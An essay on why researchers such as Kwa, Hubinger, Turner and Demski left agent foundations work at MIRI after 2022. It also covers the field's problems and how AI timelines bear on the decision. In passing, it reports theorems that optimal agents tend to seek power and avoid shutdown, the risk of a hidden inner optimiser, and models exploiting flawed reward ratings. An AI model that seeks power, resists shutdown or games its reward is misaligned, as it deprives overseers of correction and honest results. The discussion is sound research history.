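# Why mathematically trained researchers left agent foundations after 2022

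## What was agent foundations, and why did it attract mathematicians?

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents are, how they should reason and decide, and how people could reliably give them a goal. It is part of AI alignment, which addresses the technical problem of making highly capable AI systems do what their creators want and nothing else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was the main organization doing this research from 2013 to 2024. After 2022, a number of agent foundations researchers, most of them trained in mathematics, computer science or physics, moved to other work on the risks of AI.

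An agent, in this literature, is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The standard theory of how an agent should choose gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the agent wants that outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

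Here a is the action and the sum runs over all outcomes o. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli introduced utility in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory an axiomatic basis in 1944. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* recounts that early AI researchers defined intelligence as this kind of rationality. An idealised agent is a mathematical model of such a perfect or near-perfect decision maker.

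Most current AI is built with deep learning. Engineers take a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, and change those numbers little by little, usually by gradient descent, until the network does well on its training task. They don't write the finished system's reasoning by hand and can't simply read it off the numbers afterwards. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Empirical alignment work is a broader term for alignment research based on experiments with existing AI models.

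### The original problems

MIRI published its research agenda in December 2014, with six supporting papers (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure that the agent lets its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of their technical problems concerned reliability. The theory of idealised agents handles that question well if the agent has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it acts on. No real machine meets either condition, and the problems below come from removing them.

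One problem in agent foundations was how to reason under logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory describes ignorance of facts and assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from the facts in hand. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a closed box containing a complicated Rube Goldberg machine, where a ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. A person who does not know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty. A person with the full blueprint may also be unable to work out where the ball will emerge, but standard probability theory cannot represent this second kind of uncertainty, because the blueprint already determines the answer. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why it is not enough to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them after each new proof. By a consequence of Gödel's incompleteness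 theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, and a reasoner who keeps updating on proven statements ends up with beliefs that swing back and forth without ever settling.

Decision theory is the study of which available action is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose a deterministic program plays this game against a perfect copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning, the program treats the copy's move as fixed while comparing its own options, so it chooses betrayal. But the copy will make the same move, so the only possible results are mutual betrayal and mutual cooperation, and cooperation is better. To see this, the program has to work out what would happen if its algorithm gave a different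 output from the one it will in fact give, and what that would imply for every other machine running the algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the question quickly becomes harder, since the opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or match the program's choices only 98% of the time.

The problem of trusting a smarter successor is called Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict a mind smarter than their own. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone driving to an unfamiliar city, who plans the route but not each footstep and trusts a later self to manage the rest. An AI system that designs its own replacement needs the same kind of trust, with far more at stake. It cannot check in advance what the replacement would do in every situation, since then the replacement would not be any smarter.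 It also cannot justify its trust by arguing that its own reasoning is sound and that its successor reasons the same way, because results in logic going back to Gödel show that a formal system that allows this argument is inconsistent.

Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent that is part of, and smaller than, the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never needs to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, with no clear boundary between her and it. Her mind is too small to store a complete, accurate model of that world, and she is made of the same material as everything else in it, so events can alter her and she can alter herself. The computer scientist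 Marcus Hutter's AIXI provides a theory for agents like Alexei. It is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable and, like Alexei, sits outside its environment. Emmy has no such theory, although every physical AI system is in her position. By 2019 Demski and Garrabrant treated the older problems as aspects of embedded agency and added another, the risk that an agent's search for good plans creates a second optimiser inside it with its own goals.

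### The wager

Nobody in 2014 could say what kind of AI would first match human beings, so Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, whether it arrived in ten years or in a hundred. MIRI chose open problems that its researchers would be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". If a problem remained open even for a machine with vast computing power and a very simple goal, more realistic conditions were unlikely to remove it. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand agents in general first, betting that this understanding would apply to whatever AI somebody built.

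Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda uses the history of computer chess to argue for the value of theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and countermoves. No computer could ever build the full tree, but Shannon had specified exactly what a practical program approximates. Without that specification, a programmer would struggle to justify confidence in any shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar specification for general intelligence. They granted that applications have often come before theory, but claimed that certain theoretical insights must come first where a mistake can cost lives. They accepted the risk that work started early might turn out to be irrelevant.

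How the theory would reach a real system was less clear. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, collected the arguments for the programme, whose core they call by MIRI's older name, "highly reliable agent designs", and found four that people had been running together:

- Incidental utility: the research teaches something useful about how AI decision-making can fail, with no claim that it matters more than other alignment work.
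- Deconfusion: this is MIRI's word for research that turns a vague or contradictory idea into one precise enough to work with. On this argument, alignment without such research resembles a flight to the Moon without calculus or Newtonian physics.
- Precise specification: a sufficiently exact theory would let engineers build a safe agent from the ground up.
- Prediction: a theory could be so exact that it forecasts roughly what any agent will do, including one with incomprehensible workings.

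Rice and Manheim compare precise specification and prediction to the logician's "there exists" and "for all", because specification needs a theory that covers at least one advanced AI system, while prediction needs one that covers them all. If the leading companies reach advanced AI through deep learning, a blueprint for another kind of system helps only if they can be persuaded to switch. A theory of arbitrary agents would apply directly to their networks, but it is much harder to find. Deconfusion is a more modest aim than either, so the case for it is harder to refute. It was also the case that MIRI itself stressed. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) said that solutions to these problems would not directly show anyone how to build a well-aligned system, but would give later developers a clear view of what they had to solve.

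Sympathetic outsiders found the case for the programme hard to state. *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, by a staff member of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that the organisation spent more than 100 hours trying to write out detailed arguments for it. The results did not seem to capture MIRI's views well and did not persuade the staff. The author turned to a simpler argument, that nobody can satisfactorily explain how an AI system should reason and make decisions, and that it matters that people know what they are doing when they build one, so basic science is appealing. That is a reasonable ground for funding some research, but it gives little guidance on which theorems would help, or how soon.

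### Why it suited mathematicians

The daily work consisted of definitions and proofs. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Alex Altair, who works in the field, describes his routine as reading mathematics books, pacing while he thinks, and trying to state and prove theorems. He says he has never felt the need for an experiment. He compares the field to the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out what a machine can and cannot compute in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. He could do this because computation is the same whatever material carries it out, and Altair thinks this is also true of agency. He concedes that, unlike in ordinary mathematics, researchers do not yet know which mathematical objects they should study. Much of the skill therefore lies in finding good definitions, a task that mathematicians and theoretical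 physicists tend to enjoy.

Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem gives the flavour. A program may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that five leads to more money than ten, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. This looks foolproof. Now let P be the statement "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose that P has a proof. The program, given enough time, finds the proof and takes the five. Then P is true: the first half holds because the program does get 5, and the second half holds because in logic a statement of the form "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove that much about itself. Löb's theorem, a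 result of 1955, states that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P:

□(□P → P) → □P

where □ means "it is provable that". Hence P really is provable, and the program takes the five dollars. A student of mathematical logic can follow every step without any knowledge of neural networks, and can see at the end that something is wrong with the usual idea of what an agent "could" do.

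MIRI looked for people of this kind. Its 2018 Update says that until then the institute had known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". Many of its staff had backgrounds in physics, especially fundamental physics, and its programmers leaned towards type theory, formal logic and probability. Applicants did not need a doctorate or machine learning experience. MIRI offered them problems close to basic questions about intelligence and the structure of reality, and a place in a tradition. The post compares the work to Georg Cantor's on infinity and to James Clerk Maxwell's equations, which compressed hundreds of pages of Michael Faraday's notes into a few lines. Soares and Fallenstein had also deliberately picked topics that few others were working on, so a capable newcomer could soon find an open problem.

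### MIRI's course to 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, believing that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that belief, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Agent foundations became a main focus in 2013, according to the institute's own account in MIRI (2024).

In 2016 MIRI opened a second line of research, studying what design principles would keep increasingly capable learning systems in line with their operators' interests (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*). MIRI retitled the 2014 agenda "Agent Foundations" that year to help tell the two apart.

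A separate and more expensive effort began in 2017, when MIRI announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations (MIRI, 2017). The 2018 Update outlines these directions. Staff wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions quickly. They wanted new low-level foundations for optimisation, a transparent alternative to gradient descent that could be used to build an AI system people could align. The effort called for engineers as well as mathematicians, and MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders could not judge the work.

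In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), the executive director Nate Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the underlying theory. He argued that alignment work has to be done before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human being, and that the programme had failed partly because it was moving too slowly to meet that deadline.

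Soares was explicit that by this he meant the attempt to find practical foundations for AI that bypass gradient descent, and MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) likewise identifies the research that MIRI was scaling back as the directions of the 2018 Update. This is easy to mistake for a verdict on agent foundations because the same institute ran both programmes, both aimed at deconfusion, and the 2018 Update had warned that anyone who didn't find the older work appealing would probably dislike the new work too. But the December strategy post names two pieces of agent foundations as the institute's most interesting public work of the year: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which do not assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which models reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true world.

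A MIRI employee drew the same distinction in a personal comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, calling the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and a later, many-person research push a good bet that produced essentially nothing. The comment is weak support, because it comes from an interested party and dates the push to 2020 and 2021, which does not fit MIRI's own chronology. The 2020 documents are sufficient evidence of what Soares had given up on. His complaint about speed could apply to any slow research, including work on theorems, but MIRI did not yet cut agent foundations because of it. The team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though the institute made no effort to expand it.

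## Who left after 2022, and what record of their reasons exists?

MIRI's agent foundations team, which still existed at the end of 2022, was gone by mid-2024. By then, several people who had done theoretical work on agents, at MIRI and elsewhere, had moved to other work, and a few of them explained why in public. The longest explanation is *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a dialogue on the internet forum LessWrong in which two users question Kwa about his year at the institute. Evan Hubinger announced his move to the AI company Anthropic in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023). Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) after MIRI closed his team. Alex Turner, who had proved theorems about idealised agents as a doctoral student, gave his reasons in October 2024, almost two years after he changed course.

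| Name | Training and earlier theoretical work | New work | Date of change | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa | Computer science at Caltech; a year at MIRI on the sharp left turn and idealised agents | Interpretability, then METR | 2023 | Wanted better feedback loops | Bird Concept and colleagues |
| Evan Hubinger | Inner alignment at MIRI | Theory and experiments at Anthropic | January 2023 | Wanted to be "closer to the action" | *Why I’m joining Anthropic* |
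| Alex Turner | Doctoral research at Oregon State University; theorems on power-seeking | Interpretability and steering of neural networks | End of 2022 | Wanted concrete impact; tired of arguing online | Turner's own account, October 2024 |
| Abram Demski | Embedded agency and tiling agents at MIRI | The same research, without an employer | Mid-2024 | MIRI eliminated his team | *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* |

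Four accounts are a small sample, and most are forum posts with comments from readers who know the people involved. Someone who left for a better salary or after a quarrel has less reason to post about it, and other researchers may have explained their moves elsewhere. The accounts can show why particular people left, but not how common each reason was.

Secrecy limits the record further. Kwa's team worked inside an information bubble, and nothing Nate Soares told its members could leave the bubble without his approval. Kwa says the fear was that MIRI's way of thinking would spread to the AI companies and speed up their progress. But the project existed to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so members could hardly tell which ideas were their own to share, and Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing anything. Raemon, one of the two questioners, had heard similar things about MIRI before,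 always with the same confidentiality. By September 2023 Kwa worried less about speaking, because a year of work had produced no impressive research. Someone who left with results that MIRI considered dangerous could say much less, so the public record probably overrepresents failed projects.

The four accounts also describe different events. Kwa chose to stop, Hubinger and Turner kept much of their question but changed the method, and Demski lost his post but wanted to carry on. Demski's departure was not a judgment against agent foundations, so a simple count of departures would overstate how many researchers rejected it. It helps to ask whether each person would have continued the same work if it had still been funded.

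### Choosing to stop

Kwa studied computer science at Caltech, according to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and later employed him. He came to MIRI in September 2022 to join a new team with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, separate from Garrabrant and Demski's agent foundations team. Three more people joined in 2023. Soares mentored the team loosely, about four hours a day, one week in every six.

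They first studied the sharp left turn, a hypothesised point at which an AI's abilities extend to new domains but its alignment does not. They then studied how an idealised agent reasons when it chooses actions by their consequences, which is agent foundations by any definition. Kwa went part-time in March 2023 and left in September, having concluded that the project offered too few concrete problems and too little feedback. He cut his hours while he still had the job, so continued pay would not have kept him working on it full-time.

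His testimony, however, is about how the work looks to a capable beginner, not a veteran of the field. He says that nobody on the team except Barnett, who had a master's degree in physics, had more than a year and a half of research experience, and he came to believe that this kind of problem requires far more.

The dialogue has one advantage over the other accounts, because colleagues replied to it in the same place. Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023, called his own experience strongly positive, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Soares, who had only skimmed the dialogue, replied that Hebbar had asked him for mentoring and that he had reluctantly agreed, on the understanding that he would give it only intermittent attention. He thought this explained much of what might look like careless management. Both men also questioned Kwa's complaint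 about the lack of concrete problems. Gillen found it odd, because turning vague confusion into concrete problems was a large part of the skill the team was trying to learn. Soares felt that the complaint left out some context, though he struggled to say what. Kwa reread his criticisms before he published the dialogue on 2 October 2023, and stood by them.

"Stopped" is still a little too strong. After MIRI, Kwa worked on interpretability through MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, and on several projects with the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso. One result was InterpBench, a set of small neural networks with known internal mechanisms, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds the right answer.

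Another was a piece of mathematics. Developers often train a language model to get high ratings from a second model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Kwa and his co-authors studied what happens when the ratings contain errors. If extreme errors are rare enough, the penalty works well. If they are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), the model can get very high ratings without becoming more useful. The work examines how pursuing a flawed goal goes wrong, a theme that would have fit MIRI's research, but it starts from a training method that companies use. Kwa was already posting on related mathematics in May 2023, while working part-time at the institute.

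Kwa had given up on a way of working at a time when there was little to test it on, but he still saw value in theories of agents. After a machine learning conference in 2024, he wrote that most of the danger from AI comes from goal-directed agents. He thought little research addressed them because good examples did not exist yet. He expected such examples within one to three years, and thought researchers needed to have the right questions and "theoretical frameworks" ready by then.

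Tsvi Benson-Tilsen may be a similar case to Kwa, but the evidence is second-hand. He is a mathematician who spent seven years at MIRI, then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human germline engineering, the alteration of genes that children inherit. Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), a podcast interview, describes the idea that smarter people could tackle alignment. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026) reports that he concluded he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and that he doubts anybody now alive is.

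That is a journalist's paraphrase. Benson-Tilsen's profile on the funding site Manifund records the change of field without giving a reason. The closest statement there in his own words is a comment in *human intelligence amplification @ Berkeley Genomics Project*, where he raises the possibility that sufficiently smart people could make fast progress on alignment more easily than they could persuade the world to stop building AGI. He offers this as one consideration in an argument about strategy and says he is unsure of the conclusion. The comment fits the paraphrase but does not explain why he left MIRI, so he is not in the table. If the paraphrase is right, his complaint differs from Kwa's because it is about a shortage of ability, which a more concrete list of problems would not fix.

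### Keeping the question and changing the method

Hubinger worked at the edge of agent foundations. At MIRI he studied inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal it was trained to pursue. That problem includes the danger of a second optimiser, which Demski and Garrabrant had treated as part of embedded agency. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, written no later than December 2019, he said he expected to keep collaborating with researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, among others.

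In his leaving post of January 2023, he wrote that he was moving because "things are heating up". He said that large language models were becoming frightening, that much remained to be understood about them, and that he wanted to be near them. He planned to divide his time between theory and experiment. At the start of the post, he told readers not to infer that he had anything in particular against MIRI, was giving up theoretical research, or had substantially changed his beliefs about AI safety.

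Hubinger's compliments to MIRI are weak evidence of his views, because people changing jobs have good reason to be tactful about both employers. His plan to continue theoretical work is more informative, since he had no need to promise it. By his own account, he wanted better access to the systems he was worried about, which does not imply that he thought theory had failed. He later became head of Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own alignment methods.

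Turner's case is harder to classify because he changed his mind about the theory and about the method at different times. He was a graduate student at Oregon State University when he discussed two of his theoretical papers on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI alignment research. In the first, he proposed a penalty to discourage an AI system from causing large side effects. It penalizes the system whenever an action changes its ability to achieve a range of other, randomly chosen goals. For instance, smashing a vase incurs a penalty because the system can no longer achieve any goal that needs the vase.

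The second paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, used a similar idea to define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner and his co-authors proved that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. The theorems concern agents that always choose optimally, so they belong to the study of idealised agents even though Turner wasn't at MIRI. By his own count, he proved 281 theorems for his thesis.

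Early in 2022 Turner and a colleague, Quintin Pope, came to believe that the standard arguments about AI goals were badly wrong. They developed shard theory, according to which a trained system has many goals that different situations activate, instead of one fixed goal that it maximises. Turner moved to experiments only at the end of that year. He gives three reasons: AI was moving quickly and he wanted a concrete impact; he was emotionally tired of arguing with people on LessWrong; and Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. As Turner remembers the advice, the way to win people over to a theory is to do something they can't do, and explain the theory when they ask how.

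He followed it almost at once, and in January 2023 began studying a small neural network that steered a simulated mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. Shard theory led him to expect the network to have several goals that depended on the situation, and he and his collaborators reported finding them inside it. They could often send the mouse to a place they chose by changing a single number inside the network. This work led to steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a network's internal activity to change what it does, and he soon began applying them to language models.

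Turner dropped the theorems about optimal policies but kept his question about how a trained system comes to have goals. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he attacked much of the older case for AI risk, and he now regards thousands of hours of his own work on power-seeking as misdirected. When he lost faith in the old models, he first spent most of a year building another theory, so that loss of faith alone doesn't seem to explain his move to experiments. By his own account, he switched because the field was moving fast and debate was futile. This is a recollection, though, and may put his reasons in a neater order than they occurred to him. He later joined Google DeepMind and has since left.

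### Losing the post

MIRI announced in a 2024 newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, but rejected the idea. It also rejected keeping the team as an independent group with its own restricted funding, which MIRI would have received and administered as fiscal sponsor.

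One reader responded by asking how Garrabrant, Demski and the others were "going to eat". Another had drafted an open letter against the closure, but after talking to the team decided that the team would be healthier on its own than inside an organisation with no hope for its work. This reader was helping the team find a fiscal sponsor, but said its members had not yet agreed on a leadership structure or a common agenda.

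In his own account, posted in August 2024, Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, where MIRI had used the phrase "parting ways". He had been out of a job for a little over a month. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs took up more of it afterwards. He had not yet secured any funding. He opened a page on Patreon, a website where supporters pledge regular payments, and a commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level to make up a salary.

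Demski expected to continue his research roughly as before. People inside and outside MIRI had told him this would be better than pivoting to another field. His main programme, tiling agents, addresses Vingean reflection, the old problem of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, especially those that keep it safe. He also asks more broadly when one intelligence can trust another. Answers might identify the conditions under which AI systems would want to keep their successors safe, and those under which people could justifiably trust an AI system. When asked in the comments whether tiling means high-fidelity copying, he answered that an agent might change almost everything about itself and still preserve the part that matters.

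Demski also asks for money in the post, so he had an incentive to present his programme as worth continuing. But he planned to continue even though having no salary gave him a strong incentive to do something else. His departure is evidence of what MIRI's leaders thought of agent foundations in 2024, and a reason not to assume that the researchers agreed with them.

Secret research at MIRI had left Demski feeling burned out. There had always been an idea that something would happen if the team got a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought that secrecy slowed the research significantly, because it removed the feedback that public work receives. Kwa made much the same complaint and went looking for other problems. Demski planned to keep working on his problem without the secrecy, by writing more on public forums and opening more of his research calls to anyone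 who wanted to listen.

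## Did shorter timelines make the work look too slow?

MIRI's leaders closed Demski's team because they doubted that its research could produce results in time. In AI safety, timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds human ability across most work. The argument from short timelines against agent foundations has five steps:

1. A theory of agents that would help anyone build a safe AI system is still many years away.
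2. Much of the remaining work must happen in sequence, so extra researchers would speed it up only slightly.
3. AI that matches human ability may arrive before the theory does.
4. A theory that arrives after such AI comes too late to make it safe.
5. The work is therefore unlikely to pay off, and the people doing it would achieve more elsewhere.

Theoretical work depends more on sequence than most other alignment research does. Two hundred researchers can each test a different behaviour of a language model and all finish in the same month, but in serial work each stage depends on the result of the one before. Löb's theorem of 1955 built on Gödel's results of 1931, and the analysis of the five-and-ten problem builds on Löb's theorem. More logicians might have shortened the gaps, but they could not have worked on all three at once. Agent foundations looks heavily serial because its researchers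 are still searching for the right definitions, and later theorems depend on those. A nearer deadline therefore hurts theory more than it hurts experiments, even if the field gains a lot of money and people.

Soares and Fallenstein had chosen problems that would stay relevant whenever advanced AI arrived, but their chance of solving them in time always depended on how soon that happened.

### MIRI's change of plan

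In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median forecast put AGI nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher predicted 52. MIRI published these forecasts in a January 2024 strategy update but gave no earlier figures, so the poll doesn't show how far the forecasts had moved.

The institute's reaction to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, is better evidence that views changed. Some staff found the models more impressive than they had expected. They already had short timelines, and now thought it more plausible that developers could build a dangerous AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas.

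MIRI concluded that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, and began seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its timelines were only part of the reason, because MIRI had also found politicians and the public far more receptive than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and a US Senate forum opened with the participants' estimates of the probability of doom. Until recently, MIRI had placed more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. It had since become less hopeful about a technical solution and more hopeful about an agreement, and either change alone would have drawn it away from mathematics.

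Soares and Yudkowsky had a further objection, which the update mentions only in a footnote. They believe that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. On this view, even thirty more years would be of limited use to researchers at their present level of intelligence. A journalist attributed a similar reason to Benson-Tilsen.

Others at MIRI disagreed. In another footnote, a colleague named Lisa, presumably the Lisa Thiergart whom the update thanks, said that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term. She wanted MIRI to hire more experimental staff and to use its experience in agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks that could support safety standards.

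MIRI announced the closure in its June 2024 newsletter and attributed Soares and Yudkowsky's growing pessimism about the team's work to the rapid progress of AI capabilities in recent years. The leadership made the decision, not the researchers who lost their jobs.

MIRI was not short of money either. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. It also said that alignment research, across the whole field as well as at MIRI, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Because this judgment covers much more than agent foundations, someone who accepts it has a reason to leave theory for politics, but no particular reason to leave it for interpretability.

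### Buying time

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez made a similar case for leaving technical work before MIRI changed course. In their November 2022 post, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, they argued that about half of alignment researchers should try to delay AGI instead. They estimated that about a fifth were doing so. Only a few months earlier, they had been urging almost every technically able person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. They assumed that AGI would probably arrive in five to fifteen years and that existing approaches to alignment were unlikely to work.

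Their main reason was that a researcher who delays AGI by a year gives everyone else in the field an extra year. They thought the best alignment researchers might be 50 to 100 times as productive as the typical one, so a typical researcher could do more good by giving the best ones more time than by doing alignment research. An extra year just before AGI would be especially valuable, because the field would be larger, and researchers would know what kind of system they were dealing with and could use AI assistants. A delay would also add serial time, which hiring more researchers can't do.

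The methods they had in mind included talking to staff at AI companies and building tests that might persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model. One of their examples, a project led by Beth Barnes, grew into METR, where Kwa later worked. They also counted Turner's paper on power-seeking as buying time, because it stated an old worry precisely enough that people in machine learning might take it seriously. So theorems about idealised agents could serve a political purpose even if they never helped anyone design a safe machine.

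A reader named Linch objected to the post with a rough headcount. If about 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, the average person is about a hundred times worse at changing the total pace of AI than at adding to alignment research. Anyone who switches would therefore need to be exceptionally good at causing delay. The post's rough calculation, which was still being revised, was that one hour spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of research. The two estimates differ mainly over whether influence is proportional to numbers. One person who invents a test that makes a leading company stop for six months could have far more effect than a headcount suggests, but Linch's calculation is a good reason for caution about ordinary outreach.

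Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the world would be much worse if many people followed Larsen and colleagues' advice to buy time. He argued in his reply that telling people how powerful AI will be mostly makes them want to be involved in building it, and that a community organised around persuasion soon stops thinking clearly. He still considered some attempts to buy time among the best things he could do.

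In their proposal, Larsen and his co-authors still wanted people with promising ideas about the core of the problem to continue working on theory, and most of the benefit they claimed for a delay depended on someone using the extra time for research. They were less clear about how to find those people. They thought six to twelve months of work would often show whether someone had a chance of becoming one of the best researchers, but conceded that it was extremely hard to tell who among the top tenth of junior researchers would do so. Neither Kwa nor the others who publicly described their departures cited the proposal as a reason for leaving.

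### An illustration in numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the forecast matters. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive in every year, provided that it has not arrived already. Let m be the median wait for AGI in years. The chance that a research programme lasting T years finishes before AGI is then

P = 2^(−T/m)

because the chance of still being without AGI halves every m years. Nobody knows how long agent foundations would take, so 15 years will serve purely as an illustration. With a median of nine years, as in MIRI's poll, AGI has about a 7% chance of arriving in any given year, and the programme finishes first about 31% of the time. With a median of four years, the yearly chance is about 16% and the programme finishes first only about 7% of the time.

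Research with a low chance of finishing could still be a good choice if the result would be valuable enough. If the median estimate for AGI is nine years away, a three-year experimental project finishes before AGI about 79% of the time, and the theory has to be about 2.5 times as valuable as the project to be the better bet. If the median is four years away, the theory has to be eight times as valuable. Shorter timelines therefore weaken the case for slow research, but whether it is still the better choice depends on what the theory would achieve.

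The calculation also assumes that an unfinished theory is worthless. If the same programme instead produced useful results at an even rate over its 15 years, about 59% of them would arrive before AGI with a nine-year median, and about 36% with a four-year median. Which assumption is better depends on what the theory is for. An exact specification of a safe agent is of little use when half complete. Deconfusion, the aim that MIRI stressed, can help in pieces. A better concept of trust or optimisation might guide an engineer who never sees the rest of the theory. Short timelines are therefore a weaker objection to agent foundations as MIRI usually defended it than to the more ambitious goal of an exact specification. Even so, useful pieces must reach the companies building AI early enough for them to act on them.

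### Could the theory arrive sooner?

One reader of MIRI's strategy update thought the institute had assumed slow progress too quickly. The reader estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and drew a comparison with late nineteenth-century physicists. Those physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they believed carried light, because they took absolute rest for granted. Progress looked impossible until Einstein dropped the assumption. The reader cited Einstein's 1905 papers, Newton's early work and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* as evidence that conceptual progress can arrive suddenly and from people who had seemed to be doing something odd. The reader wanted more researchers with independent starting points, and worried about the growing push towards policy and established agendas.

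The examples support part of this. They show that outsiders are poor judges of how close a conceptual breakthrough is, so a lack of visible progress is weak evidence that a field is decades from success. But they do not show that the work is quick. Darwin took 22 years from starting his notebooks on the subject in 1837 to publishing in 1859, longer than the 15 years in the illustration. The examples are also famous because they succeeded, while people forget the many odd projects that led nowhere. A chance of sudden success is a good reason to fund several independent thinkers, but it gives an individual researcher much less assurance that a particular line of work will succeed within nine years.

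AI might shorten the work. Larsen and his co-authors thought that a year of alignment research with AI assistants could achieve as much as five to ten ordinary years. The reader who drafted an open letter against the closure of the MIRI team also argued that the research should be ready for a period when AI could help with it. If AI assistance cut the 15-year programme to ten years, the chance of finishing first would rise from 31% to 46% with a nine-year median, and from 7% to 18% with a four-year median.

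Demski described his own attempts to get such help in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that followed the release of the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025. A language model could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, like an interactive textbook, but it made basic mistakes as soon as he asked it to apply the ideas in a new way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, it usually produced something plausible that assumed the conclusion somewhere. Newer models made the same kind of error, but it was harder to spot.

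Models have become far better at mathematics since then, so these failures don't show what they can prove in late 2026. But Demski's explanation of how they improved suggests a limit that may last longer. Companies give models problems whose answers a computer can grade, then train them on the reasoning that reaches the right answer. This method suits proofs, because a program can check them, but no program can grade whether a definition of agency is the right one. Agent foundations needs both proofs and definitions, so even if AI made proving theorems nearly effortless, someone could still have to work out which theorems matter.

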